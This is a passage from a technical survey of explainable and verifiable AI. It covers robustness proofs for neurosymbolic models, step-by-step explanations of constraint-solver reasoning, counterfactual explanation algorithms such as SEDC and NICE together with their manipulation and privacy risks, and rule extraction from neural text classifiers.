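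The circuit consists only of additions, subtractions and multiplications, so Manginas and colleagues attach it to the network as extra layers and give the whole model to an existing network verifier.

### Sums of digits and dashcam images

The first experiment used sums of two to six handwritten digits. The comparison method used the same intervals for the network but an exact solver for the circuit. With ε at 0.001, these were the shares of sums that each method could prove robust:

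| Digits in the sum | Exact solver for the circuit | Intervals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 76.7% |

The intervals are almost as precise as the exact solver's results, and the time needed to compute them grows far more slowly. With ε at 0.01 and five digits, the exact solver did not finish a single sum in 72 hours. An older exact verifier, Marabou, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

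The percentages fall about as much as one would expect if 95% of single digits were provably robust and a sum were robust only when all its digits were. The addition rule therefore did not make the model more robust, and each extra digit was another place where a small change could make the sum wrong.

The second experiment used 3,143 dashcam images from ROAD-R, a collection of real driving videos. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The rules were that the car must brake for a red light or a car in front, and that it does exactly one of the two actions. An image counted as robust if the probability that the rules hold stayed above 0.5 for every allowed change:

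| ε | Share proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each proof took less than a tenth of a second on images of 240 by 320 pixels, so the method is fast enough. Its weakness is that the proofs cover only tiny changes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. No proofs succeeded for changes of a quarter of that size, which are too small for the image file to record.

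A proof can fail even when no attack exists, because simple intervals become very loose over six layers. Manginas and colleagues suggest using tighter bounds, like those in α,β-CROWN, and training networks to be verifiable. Such training could help a lot, judging by Kaulen's classifiers, for which many proofs cover changes of two whole brightness levels or more. In the driving model, the circuit was small and nearly all the looseness came from the networks. Progress on verifying neurosymbolic models like this one therefore depends mostly on progress on verifying purely neural ones.

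### What a proof about small changes leaves open

A robustness proof covers the region around one input, so each new photograph needs its own proof. If nobody knows the photograph's correct label, the proof shows only that the model's answer is stable. A model can be robust around a photograph of a stop sign even if it misclassifies the sign as a speed limit.

The region may also leave out the changes that matter. Turning a camera slightly changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, which no small ε allows. One task in the competition instead models how each pixel changes as a camera moves, but it covers shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another task draws a box around the numerical vectors that represent a sentence and its paraphrases for the classifier. Verifiers found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes, but a point in a box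 may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

A proof can cover every possible input when a network has only a few input variables. The competition included twelve small networks that certify the safety of control systems with two to six measurements, and verifiers had to check each one over its whole range of states. Three tools settled all twelve cases. Camera images have too many pixels for a proof over every possible image, and no formula defines which images contain a pedestrian.

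Neurosymbolic models seem to solve only part of that problem. They make a property such as "the car brakes if there is a red light" easy to write in terms of concepts, but the proofs for the dashcam images only connect the outputs of two networks, so they would also hold for a detector that consistently misses the light. Marconato and colleagues count verification among the uses that reasoning shortcuts undermine. Someone still has to compare the detector with labelled images to find out whether "red light" means a red light, and the measured error rate this gives is weaker than a proof.

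## Explaining a constraint solver's reasoning step by step

Users of a constraint solver often can't tell why it gave a particular answer, even though people write every rule and the solver applies the rules exactly. Constraint solvers contain no neural network, so they have no learned "red light" detector that might be detecting something else.

A constraint problem consists of variables, the values each variable may take, and constraints, which are rules about which values can go together. In a sudoku, the variables are the cells, the values are 1 to 9, and the rules forbid repeats in a row, column or block. In *Thinking big*, an interview by Scallan (2026), Gene Freuder, a pioneer of the field, also mentions scheduling and design problems. He was once told that French railways used constraint solving to schedule their locomotives.

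Each rule may be easy to read, but a solver can try millions of combinations and then output only a list of values. A nurse who wants to know why she got the night shift would have to work through the staffing rules and all her colleagues' requests herself.

### Why Ann has the fish

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each have one pet, and the pets are a cat, a dog and a fish. Bob has the cat and Ann does not have the dog, so Ann must have the fish. To explain this, a computer can assume the opposite and look for a contradiction:

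1. Ann does not have the fish (the assumption).
2. Bob has the cat.
3. Ann does not have the dog.
4. Ann has one of the three pets.
5. No two people have the same pet.

These five statements can't all be true, but any four of them can. Without statement 2, Ann could have the cat, and without statement 3, she could have the dog. Without statement 4, she could have no pet, and without statement 5, she could share the cat with Bob. The five statements are therefore a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a contradictory set that stops being contradictory when any member is removed. The four statements other than the assumption are the explanation. "Minimal" means only that every member is necessary, so a larger problem may have another such set with fewer members.

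Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) built a general method on this idea in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*. At the time, all three worked at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-speaking university in Brussels. Guns also had a post at KU Leuven by 2021, and Bogaerts by 2025.

These explanations are guaranteed to be faithful to the rules, because the conclusion follows logically from the statements listed. Post-hoc explanations of neural networks usually lack this guarantee. However, the explanations do not retrace the solver's search, which may have reached the answer by a different route.

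The rules may also be wrong. If someone enters "Bob has the cat" when Bob has the dog, the explanation can be logically valid but it describes the wrong problem. Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2021) reused ten logic puzzles for *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* and found that software had mistranslated part of one puzzle from English into logic. A readable explanation at least shows people which rules it relies on, so they may notice such a mistake.

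### A sequence of easy steps

Bogaerts and colleagues developed their method after a 2019 contest for software that reads a logic puzzle in plain English, solves it and explains the solution. A whole puzzle needs many explanations, each of which can use facts from earlier ones. To keep the steps simple, they gave each one a cost:

cost = base cost + number of known facts used + 5 × number of rules used

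The base cost of a step depends on the kind of rules it uses. General rules, such as "no two people have the same pet", are the same in every puzzle, while clues belong to one puzzle. A step that uses a single general rule has a base cost of 0, and a step that combines several has a base cost of 100. A step that uses clues has a base cost of 100 per clue.

If the program has already recorded the two clues about Ann and Bob as known facts, there are two ways to explain Ann's fish:

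| Step | Facts | Rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has the fish, all in one step | 2 | 2 | 112 |
| Ann does not have the cat, because Bob has it | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Ann has the fish, because she has neither the cat nor the dog | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The program always picks the simplest available step next, so it gives the two short steps instead of the long one. This greedy choice doesn't guarantee the best sequence, but comparing all possible sequences would take far too long.

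Bogaerts and colleagues tested the program on nine puzzles from a booklet and on a harder one about pasta. Each booklet puzzle has a grid of 150 cells, and the explanations took 110 to 122 steps. Fewer than a fifth of these steps used a clue, and none combined two clues.

Some steps were still hard to follow. One clue in the pasta puzzle states that the person who ordered rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon. Together with three known facts, it implies that the farfalle does not cost $8. The program can break up such a step with a nested explanation, which again starts from the opposite:

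- Suppose the farfalle costs $8. Damon did not eat farfalle, so he did not pay $8.
- The farfalle then does not cost $16. Neither do two of the other dishes, so the rotini must.
- No dish costs $24, so the clue requires Damon to have paid $8, which is a contradiction.

Every nested step must be rated easier than the step it explains. The program found nested explanations for all steps that combined a clue with general rules, and these explanations averaged two to four steps, depending on the puzzle.

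Bogaerts and colleagues based the cost formula on their own observations of puzzles and did not test it on readers, so it is unclear whether people find low-cost steps easy.

### Finding the cheapest step

The program took between 15 minutes and a few hours per puzzle. Ordinary algorithms return a minimal unsatisfiable subset, but not necessarily one that is easy to follow, so the program had to run many searches for every unexplained fact.

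Gamba and colleagues replaced these with a single search for an optimal constrained unsatisfiable subset, which is a lowest-cost contradictory set among those that meet a given condition. Here the set must contain exactly one assumption of the form "this fact is false". The search therefore chooses the next fact and its explanation together, and the number of searches grows in proportion to the number of facts instead of its square.

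The algorithm relies on a simple observation. If removing a group of statements makes the rest consistent, every contradictory set must contain at least one statement from that group. Otherwise the whole set would belong to the consistent rest. A set with at least one member from each group is called a hitting set. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest set that meets the condition and contains at least one statement from every group found so far.
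2. Check whether this set is contradictory. If it is, stop.
3. If it isn't, find a situation in which the set and as many other statements as possible are true. The statements that are false in that situation form a new group.

For Ann's fish, using the statement numbers from the list above, the search goes like this:

| Proposed set | Situation in which it is true | New group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann has the dog and Bob the cat | 3 |
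| 1, 3 | Ann has the cat and Bob the dog | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Ann has no pet and Bob has the cat | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ann and Bob share the cat | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | |

The final set is certain to have the lowest total weight of any contradictory set, because every contradictory set must contain a statement from each group, and the algorithm always proposes the lowest-weight set that does. Each group in this example has only one statement, but groups in a real puzzle are larger, and the algorithm uses the weights to choose among their statements. Gamba and colleagues set the weight at 1 for a known fact, 60 for a general rule and 100 for a clue.

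On the ten puzzles, the ordinary method was faster but often missed much simpler explanations. Only one of the approaches that Gamba and colleagues compared for step 3 finished every puzzle within the two-hour limit.

Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023) tested improved versions on 403 puzzles in an extended paper with the same title. In one comparison, with an hour allowed per puzzle, the best optimal algorithm fully explained 273 puzzles and the ordinary method explained 311. In their summary, they report a more favourable result, with the new algorithms up to 56% faster on average than the ordinary method. Both methods left many puzzles without a full explanation after an hour, although people can solve puzzles of this kind by hand.

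### When there is no solution

Every fact in a logic puzzle's solution needs an explanation, but a timetable may have no solution at all. The usual explanation is then a minimal unsatisfiable subset of its rules, which can be too large to understand. In *Simplifying Step-Wise Explanation Sequences*, Bleukx, Devriendt and colleagues (2023), from KU Leuven and the VUB, explain the contradiction step by step instead. One of their examples has four rules:

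- *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 7
- *x* + *y* + *w* ≤ 4
- *x* ≤ *v*
- *v* + *z* ≤ 3

All the variables are whole numbers. *x* and *y* lie between 1 and 3, and the others between 0 and 3. The second rule limits *x* + *y* to 4, so *z* must be 3 by the first rule. The third rule makes *v* at least 1. Then *v* + *z* is at least 4, which breaks the last rule. A greedy program might also derive from the first rule that *z* is not 0, which is true but doesn't help reach the contradiction.

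The same method can explain why a solution is optimal. If the best schedule takes 40 hours, the user can add a rule that the schedule must take less than 40 hours and ask why no solution exists.

Bleukx and colleagues shorten the explanations by working backwards through a sequence, leaving out one step at a time and checking whether the rest still leads to the contradiction. They then remove any facts that the remaining steps don't need. The average number of steps fell from 80 to 26 for sudokus with a wrong entry, from 118 to 36 for factory schedules with too little time, and from 19 to 6 for problems with a deliberate modelling error. Each remaining step tends to use more facts, so a shorter explanation isn't necessarily easier.

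They also tried reducing the problem to a minimal unsatisfiable subset before explaining it. For sudokus, this made the final explanations slightly longer, at 28 steps. The hardest step then needed two rules on average instead of one, because the reduction had removed rules that were logically redundant but useful in an explanation.

### Proofs for computers and explanations for people

Constraint solvers sometimes give wrong answers because of bugs. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, but it is much harder to check a solver's claim that a puzzle has no solution. In proof logging, the solver records its deductions and a small separate program checks them, so users have to trust only the checker and not the much more complicated solver.

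A proof that a computer can check may be useless to a person. Suppose a machine has to do a four-hour job and a six-hour job, one after the other. If they start at times *x* and *y*, the rule is

*x* + 4 ≤ *y* or *y* + 6 ≤ *x*

Many solvers can't handle this "or" directly, so the modelling software adds a hidden variable *a*, which is true if the four-hour job goes first. The proof may then contain the line "*a* is false, or *x* is not 3, or *y* is not 2". The line is correct, because a four-hour job that starts at 3 can't finish by 2. But the user has never seen *a*, and the line doesn't establish any single fact about the schedule.

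Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), from KU Leuven, Delft University of Technology and the VUB, turn such proofs into explanations in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*. Their program removes each line that draws a conclusion about a hidden variable and passes its reasons on to the lines that relied on it. It then replaces the solver's rules with the user's original ones and deletes unused lines. It also removes conclusions that involve several variables, again passing on their reasons, which leaves facts such as "this job cannot start before 5". It can optionally search all the user's rules and all earlier facts for a simpler reason for each step.

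The basic conversion was about 100 times faster than their 2023 approach on sudokus and factory schedules, and even the slowest version was at least 10 times faster. The older approach also ran out of time or memory on 29 of 102 problems with modelling errors. For the problems that every method could explain, the table gives the average number of steps, followed by the number of rules in the hardest step:

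| Problem | Basic conversion | With the search for simpler reasons | 2023 approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory schedules | 24.3 steps, 2.7 rules | 2.2 steps, 1.0 rule | 2.1 steps, 1.0 rule |
| Sudokus | 85.9 steps, 7.5 rules | 62.6 steps, 3.4 rules | 37.2 steps, 1.2 rules |
| Modelling errors | 11.5 steps, 3.5 rules | 8.6 steps, 2.0 rules | 7.3 steps, 1.4 rules |

Bleukx and colleagues describe the explanations as similar in quality to those from the 2023 approach. That holds for the factory schedules, where one step with one rule was typically enough, but the sudoku explanations were much longer. The large average for the hardest sudoku step comes mainly from a few outliers, and more than half of the sudoku explanations needed only one rule per step.

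In *Towards Step-Wise Explanations of Large Search Trees*, Bleukx, Stuckey and Guns (2026) turned to harder problems, where the solver has to try many branches and abandon those that fail. They found that concise explanations in terms of the user's own rules were often still possible. However, some explanations needed contradictions nested many levels deep, and the results depended on the proof the solver had produced.

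### Which steps people prefer

All these methods treat smaller steps as easier to understand. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), from KU Leuven, Toulouse, Flanders Make and the VUB, give a counterexample in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*. They consider a sudoku step with eight known facts and one rule easier to understand than a smaller step with four facts and three rules, because the reader only has to look along one row, column or block.

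Their program learns the costs from people's choices. It shows someone two explanations, asks which is better and updates the weight *w* of each feature, such as the number of facts or rules:

new *w* = old *w* + η × (count in the rejected explanation − count in the chosen one)

The number η sets how much each choice changes the weights. Suppose both weights start at 1, η is 0.1, and someone chooses the explanation with one rule. The weight for facts falls to 0.6 and the weight for rules rises to 1.2. The weighted total of the one-rule explanation drops from 9 to 6, and that of the other drops from 7 to 6. A second identical choice would give the one-rule explanation the lower total.

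The full method, MACHOP, uses finer features and rescales them so that those with large counts don't dominate. It also avoids pairs in which one explanation is at least as good as the other on every feature, because the answer would be obvious. It favours pairs that differ in features that seem important or that it has rarely tested.

Thirty people trained MACHOP and an older learning method on sudokus. For each of the 56 steps of a new sudoku, they then compared the explanation each method had learned to prefer with the smallest one. They could also express no preference. These are the shares of comparisons in which they preferred the learned explanation:

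| Training choices | MACHOP | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 16.2% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 44.8% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 38.8% |

After MACHOP had trained on 50 choices, participants preferred the smallest explanation to MACHOP's in only 13.2% of comparisons, which is good evidence that size is a poor measure of what people like. After only ten choices, however, MACHOP did worse than the smallest explanations. The study did not compare MACHOP with hand-written cost functions like those of Bogaerts and colleagues, which already distinguish between kinds of rules. It also measured only which explanations people preferred, not whether they understood those explanations better or would notice a wrong rule more often.

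## Counterfactual explanations of classifiers: the Antwerp algorithms and their tests

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed a classifier's decision, such as "with an income of $40,000 instead of $32,000, you would have got the loan". This helps with models such as a bank's credit model, which usually contains only learned numbers, so its decisions can't be justified by citing rules that people wrote, as a constraint solver's answers can.

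In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions under the EU's data protection law. They looked for the "closest possible world" with a different outcome, but noted that several explanations may help a person more than the closest one alone. David Martens in Antwerp and Foster Provost at New York University had already published a counterfactual algorithm for document classifiers. Martens's group has since built several more and done some of the most critical work on them.

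*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) uses the loan example to set out the usual aims of a counterfactual explanation. It should change few features, because people can take in only a handful of facts at once. The changes should also be small, which is a separate aim because a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 both count as one change. The result should be plausible, so it can't require an applicant to be 140 years old. The computation also has to be fast. Belgian customs handles about 9.5 declarations a second, so an officer can't wait minutes to learn why the software flagged one.

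These aims conflict. The smallest change that flips a decision often produces a combination of values that no real applicant has. A real applicant who received the opposite decision is plausible by definition, but probably differs from the original one in many features.

### SEDC: which words to remove

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the document's class, where removing only some of them does not.

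Suppose a classifier adds up word weights and labels a web page "gambling" if the total is above 0. A page contains "casino" (weight 1.5), "bonus" (1.0) and "welcome" (0.4), and the model adds a fixed −1.2 to every page, so the score is 1.7:

| Words removed | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| casino | 0.2 | gambling |
| bonus | 0.7 | gambling |
| welcome | 1.3 | gambling |
| casino, bonus | −0.8 | other |
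| casino, welcome | −0.2 | other |
| bonus, welcome | 0.3 | gambling |

Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC, first tries removing each word alone. None of these removals changes the class, so it takes the word whose removal lowered the score most, "casino", and tries removing it together with each of the others. Removing either pair changes the class, which gives two equally short explanations. One of them contains "welcome" instead of "bonus", although "bonus" has more than twice the weight.

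The classifier labels a page as gambling if it contains "casino", or both "bonus" and "welcome", but neither explanation reveals this rule. An explanation has to include at least one word from each of these two conditions, so it is a hitting set like those in the search for constraint explanations.

For linear models like this one, Martens and Provost prove that the first explanation SEDC finds is as short as any. This is not guaranteed for nonlinear models. They tested the algorithm on 25,706 web pages from a company that keeps advertisements away from objectionable content. The vocabulary had 73,730 words, and a linear model recognised adult pages with 96.2% accuracy. Listing the model's most heavily weighted words was little help, because it took more than 2,000 of them to explain half of the adult classifications. SEDC explained 84% with at most 30 words each. The shortest explanation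 averaged 15 words and took about three seconds to find. For a nonlinear model the average was 11 words, but the search took nearly three minutes because the model was slow.

The explanations also helped to find mistakes. Some pages that the model had supposedly misclassified as adult had explanations full of explicit words, so the human labels were probably wrong. Martens and Provost excluded applications such as credit scoring, where regulators often want every possible decision to be justifiable before the system goes into use. Later papers, including Martens's own, nevertheless use loans as the standard example.

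SEDC also works on images, where it removes image segments instead of words. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* reports that SEDC took an average of 2.8 seconds per explanation on 100 photographs of cats, compared with 26 seconds for LIME and 35 seconds for SHAP, both attribution methods.

### LIME-C and SHAP-C

Checking every combination takes too long for all but the shortest documents. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) tried it on a user whom a model had classified as male from the 34 films he had watched. The smallest explanation contained six films, and finding it took almost two hours.

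LIME-C and SHAP-C are alternatives to SEDC built from LIME and SHAP. LIME removes random groups of films from the user's list, records the model's score each time and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the feature attributions. SHAP chooses and weights its samples differently, so that the attributions approximate Shapley values, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory. LIME-C and SHAP-C then remove films in order of their attributions until the predicted class changes.

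Here, an inaccurate attribution ranking only makes the explanation longer than necessary, because the algorithm checks on the real model whether the class changes.

Ramon and colleagues compared the three algorithms on ten sets of behavioural data, such as Facebook likes, and three sets of texts. An explanation could contain at most 30 features. On linear models, all three explained between 97% and 99% of cases on average. On nonlinear models, LIME-C explained 91.8%, SHAP-C 89.3% and SEDC 88.5%. The gaps were much larger on some data, such as Facebook likes, where LIME-C explained 93% and SEDC 70%. Removing a single like sometimes left a nonlinear model's score unchanged, so SEDC had to continue from an arbitrary choice and stopped searching after 50 rounds.

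SEDC was usually the fastest, with a median below 0.4 seconds on every data set, but it could take up to 212 seconds. LIME-C and SHAP-C never took more than nine seconds. SHAP-C had trouble with rare events. With 5,000 random samples, it explained 75% of one model's fraud alerts, and with 7,000 it explained up to 100%. Ramon and colleagues recommend LIME-C as the most dependable of the three, and SEDC for records with few active features. On the shortest records, removing features at random worked about as well as any of the three algorithms.

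### NICE: borrowing from a real example

A bank can't remove an applicant's age the way SEDC removes a word, so NICE starts from the most similar person in the training data whom the model correctly places in the other class. To measure similarity, it divides the difference in each numerical feature by that feature's range, counts each differing category as 1 and adds the results. It then copies this neighbour's values into the applicant's record one at a time until the decision changes.

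Suppose an applicant scores −0.5 and the model approves loans above 0. Her nearest approved neighbour differs in three features, whose effects simply add up:

| Value copied | Gain in score | Distance | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| debts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| income | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| years in current job | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |

The version of NICE designed to make few changes copies the debts, and that one change is enough. The version designed to make small changes copies the income and then the years in the job. That is two changes, but the total distance is 0.2 instead of 0.5. A third version also measures plausibility with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct typical records. A large reconstruction error suggests an unusual record. The simplest version skips the copying and returns the neighbour.

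NICE always finds a counterfactual as long as such a neighbour exists, because in the worst case it copies every value and ends up with the neighbour's own record, which the model places in the other class.

Brughmans and colleagues tested the four versions against six other algorithms on 40 data sets, with 200 cases for each of two models per data set. These are some of the results for neural networks. The ranks run from 1 (best) to 10:

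| Algorithm | Cases explained | Average time | Rank for few changes | Rank for plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, neighbour only | 100% | 4 ms | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| NICE, few changes | 100% | 15 ms | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| NICE, small changes | 100% | 20 ms | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| NICE, plausible | 100% | 81 ms | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| SEDC, adapted to tables | 78% | 46 ms | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| CFproto | 77% | 19 s | 5.4 | 5.9 |
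| DiCE | 70% | 131 s | 3.7 | 6.6 |

Explanations that made few changes mostly made small ones too, so the main conflict is between these two aims and plausibility. The unmodified neighbour did at least as well on plausibility as the version designed for plausibility, and significantly better on all four alternative measures of it.

The comparison somewhat favors NICE. An algorithm received the worst rank for any case in which it found no explanation, so NICE's perfect coverage also improved its other scores. CFproto and DiCE would also have been faster with access to the neural network's gradients, which were withheld so that all algorithms were tested under the same conditions. Still, a method that finds no explanation for a quarter of rejected applicants is of little use where the law entitles each of them to a reason.

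### Impossible people

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, compared ten algorithms, including SEDC but not NICE, on 22 data sets and nine measures. Their main finding was that some algorithms can produce counterfactuals that could not exist. Software often stores a category such as blood type as several yes-or-no columns, one per type. An algorithm that treats each column as an ordinary number can produce a patient with both type A and type O.

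CADEX found a counterfactual for 90% of the 3,925 cases, more than any other algorithm, but for only 66% once Mazzine and Martens required a realistic one. No other algorithm exceeded 33% under that requirement. On tables that mix numbers and categories, SEDC fell from 86% to 11%, though it was the best of the ten on purely numerical tables, with 61%. Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the original record, found by far the closest counterfactuals, but 77% of them did not meet the realism requirement.

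Mazzine and Martens conclude that no algorithm is best for every kind of data. They ran all ten with default settings, so better tuning might change the ranking. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) notes that such comparisons were rare for some time. A newer library and benchmark, *CEL* (2026), is now available. The 2021 ranking is more useful as evidence of a common failure than as a guide to choosing software today.

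### Picking the flattering explanation

A single algorithm can find more than one explanation for a prediction, and ten algorithms can find many more. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) illustrate this in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* with a 26-year-old woman from a well-known census data set. A model predicts that she earns less than $50,000 a year, and they used ten algorithms to find what would have to be different for the prediction to change.

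One algorithm found no counterfactual. The version of NICE that aims for few changes altered only the woman's capital gains, raising them to $8,614. DiCE raised her capital gains to $28,533 and her age to 50. SEDC returned a contradictory profile of a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married but whose family role was "wife". Two algorithms changed her sex, and several changed her race.

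A bank that used such a model for loans could show her the explanation about capital gains and withhold the others, and what it told her would still be true. Feature attributions make this kind of omission harder because they normally score all features, including sex.

To measure how often a provider could do this, Brughmans and colleagues generated explanations for the same 40 data sets and two kinds of model as in the NICE tests. For each case they calculated the share of features that at least one explanation left out. For random forests, the averages were:

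| Explanations to choose from | Features that a provider could avoid |
|---|---|
| Four algorithms that aim only for few or small changes | 97.0% |
| Six algorithms that also aim for plausibility | 98.6% |
| All ten counterfactual algorithms | 99.6% |
| All ten, plus SHAP and the rule-based method Anchors | 99.9% |

A sensitive feature that strongly drives a decision would be harder to avoid than these average percentages suggest. An explanation that changes one feature out of 14 already leaves out 93% of them, and many of those left out may hardly matter to the model. The figures are still worrying for anyone who relies on the provider's honesty. The diabetes data have eight features, of which 98.0% were avoidable on average, so at most about one case in six had a feature that every algorithm mentioned.

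Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, also found widely varying explanations when they ran ten algorithms on one credit applicant. They identify six stages at which a provider can influence the explanation. Besides choosing the algorithm, the provider can adjust its settings, rerun a randomised method until it gives a suitable explanation, or change the training data or the model.

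Explanations that disagree may help a doctor and a patient, who want the same thing. They can do harm when the provider choosing among them has interests opposed to the recipient's, as a bank does with a rejected applicant. Brughmans and colleagues therefore call for openness about how providers produce their explanations. A regulator could go further and fix the algorithm and its settings in advance. Providers would then have much less freedom to choose an explanation, but they could still adjust the model.

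Showing applicants several explanations would help too, but the provider might cherry-pick the whole set. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) is about detecting this. An applicant who receives one valid explanation and has no access to the model can't tell what other explanations the bank could have shown her.

### Finding discrimination

An auditor can instead use the same freedom to look for discrimination. If a model rejects a woman but approves an otherwise identical record marked "male", her sex made the difference in that decision.

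An explanation that changes many values may include unnecessary changes. In the census example, SEDC's explanation changes the woman's sex and five other values. It doesn't show that sex mattered unless restoring the original value for sex, while keeping the other five changes, also brings back the original decision. The definition in Martens and Provost requires this reversal, but many later algorithms don't check for it.

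Finding no such case proves much less, because a model that never receives an applicant's sex or race can still discriminate through a postcode. A single explanation also covers only one person, whereas a fairness check with Veritas can cover every possible pair.

### Other people's records

According to the NICE paper, one advantage of counterfactual explanations is that a company can give them without disclosing private data. However, the simplest version of NICE returns a real person's record from the training data as a counterexample. In the census case, it returned the complete record of a 43-year-old woman from Hong Kong, with capital gains of $8,614 and a working week of 43 hours. NICE considers only neighbours whom the model classified correctly, so the reader also learns that she earned more than $50,000.

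Someone who knows her age, origin and occupation might recognise her and learn the rest. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) cites research on such "explanation linkage attacks", and on using explanations to find out who was in the training data or to copy a company's model.

Copying fewer values reduces the exposure. The version of NICE that changed only the capital gains revealed one number about the neighbour, but its explanation was somewhat less plausible. Another defence is k-anonymity, a standard data protection technique, which would replace the exact values with ranges that fit at least *k* people. But wider ranges are more likely to include combinations that the model would reject, and then the explanation is no longer reliably true.

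Giving applicants more explanations to compare helps counter manipulation, but it also reduces privacy because each additional explanation gives an attacker more information about the model and its data.

### Acting on the advice

A counterfactual explanation is a true statement about one decision, and anyone who can run the model can check it by entering the changed record. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people generalise from an explanation of one case to unrelated cases and become overconfident. The owner of the gambling page, told to remove "casino" and "bonus", might conclude that "bonus" is always a problem, although it would have no effect on the class of a page with neither of the other two words.

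Advice about loans has a further weakness, because applicants can't change their records one value at a time. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a disconnect between a model's features and real-world actions. For example, an applicant might change employers to earn the recommended $8,000 more, but that would reset her years in the current job to zero. If the model uses that number, it may reject her again.

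The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she returns. Brughmans and colleagues simulated this by testing explanations of the neural network on a random forest trained on the same data. When NICE returned the real neighbour, the random forest also changed its decision in 94% of cases. With the version of NICE that makes the fewest changes, this fell to 68%. The explanations that are easiest to read and follow were therefore much more likely to fail on the new model.

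## Explaining language models and testing feature attributions

Feature attributions are much harder to check than counterfactual explanations, because nobody knows the right score for each word or pixel in a neural network's input. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that researchers don't even agree on what "attribution" means.

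Asking people whether an explanation looks sensible doesn't solve the problem. In the alarm example, a heat map highlighting the figure at the window would look convincing even if the network had responded to the camera shaking. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where they know at least part of the answer, because they either wrote the rule that determines the labels or changed one thing in the input and measured the effect.

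### Turning a text classifier into rules

In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018), Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans at Antwerp tried to summarise a whole neural text classifier as a list of if-then rules. As in inductive logic programming, a program learns the rules from labelled examples, but here the labels are the classifier's own predictions. The rules therefore describe how the classifier behaves, whether or not its predictions are correct.

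Their network sorted posts from internet newsgroups into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate how strongly each word in a post pushes the network towards or away from the class it predicted.
2. Keep only the direction: 1 for towards, −1 for away and 0 if the word is absent.
3. Keep the 1,000 most informative words.
4. Build a rule by adding conditions, drop the conditions that don't help on held-back posts, set aside the posts the rule covers, and start on the next rule.

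Some of the rules are unsurprising, such as the one that takes "circuit" to indicate electronics, which was correct for all 32 posts it covered. A longer rule for electronics required "key" and "medication" to be absent, which helped rule out cryptography and medicine. Other rules relied on words like "just", which seem to have little to do with any of the topics.

The rules matched the network's predictions with an F1 score of 80 out of 100. When the rules assigned a post to a class, the network nearly always did too, but the rules missed about three in ten of the posts that the network assigned to that class. The rules were also unstable, and different rule sets could describe the network about equally well. Sets that scored within one point of the best one shared only 50% to 79% of its rules, depending on the class, although they classified at least 94% of posts the same way.

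The 2018 rules were scored on the same predictions they were fitted to. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) corrected this in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* by learning the rules from training texts and scoring them on new ones. Their new method, UNRAVEL, explains LSTMs, which are networks that read a text word by word. It uses short phrases that may have gaps, so "no signs of infection" can count as "no infection".

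To test it on a known rule, they assembled 70,000 artificial documents from sentences in real hospital notes. A document got the label "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. They also used real notes and a standard set of film reviews. The table gives the F1 score for agreement with the network and the number of rules:

| Texts | Comparison method | UNRAVEL |
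|---|---|---|
| Artificial notes, four networks | 76–84, with 26–63 rules | 98–100, with 2–49 rules |
| Real notes, including discharge notes | 62, with 825 rules | 98, with 16 rules |
| Real notes, without discharge notes | did not finish | 77, with 196 rules |
| Film reviews | 70, with 10 rules | 80, with 87 rules |

The rules for the discharge notes exposed a weakness in the classifier, which relied mostly on the word "sepsis". A developer could remove that word from the notes and retrain the classifier. But on the harder notes, even with 196 rules, UNRAVEL matched the network much less closely. On film reviews, the network was 84% accurate and the rules only 71%.

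The comparison in the table also favours UNRAVEL. Its rules refer to how important a phrase was for the class the network predicted, so they already contain information about the prediction, while most of the rules it is compared with use only the words. Applying UNRAVEL's rules to a new text therefore requires running the network first.

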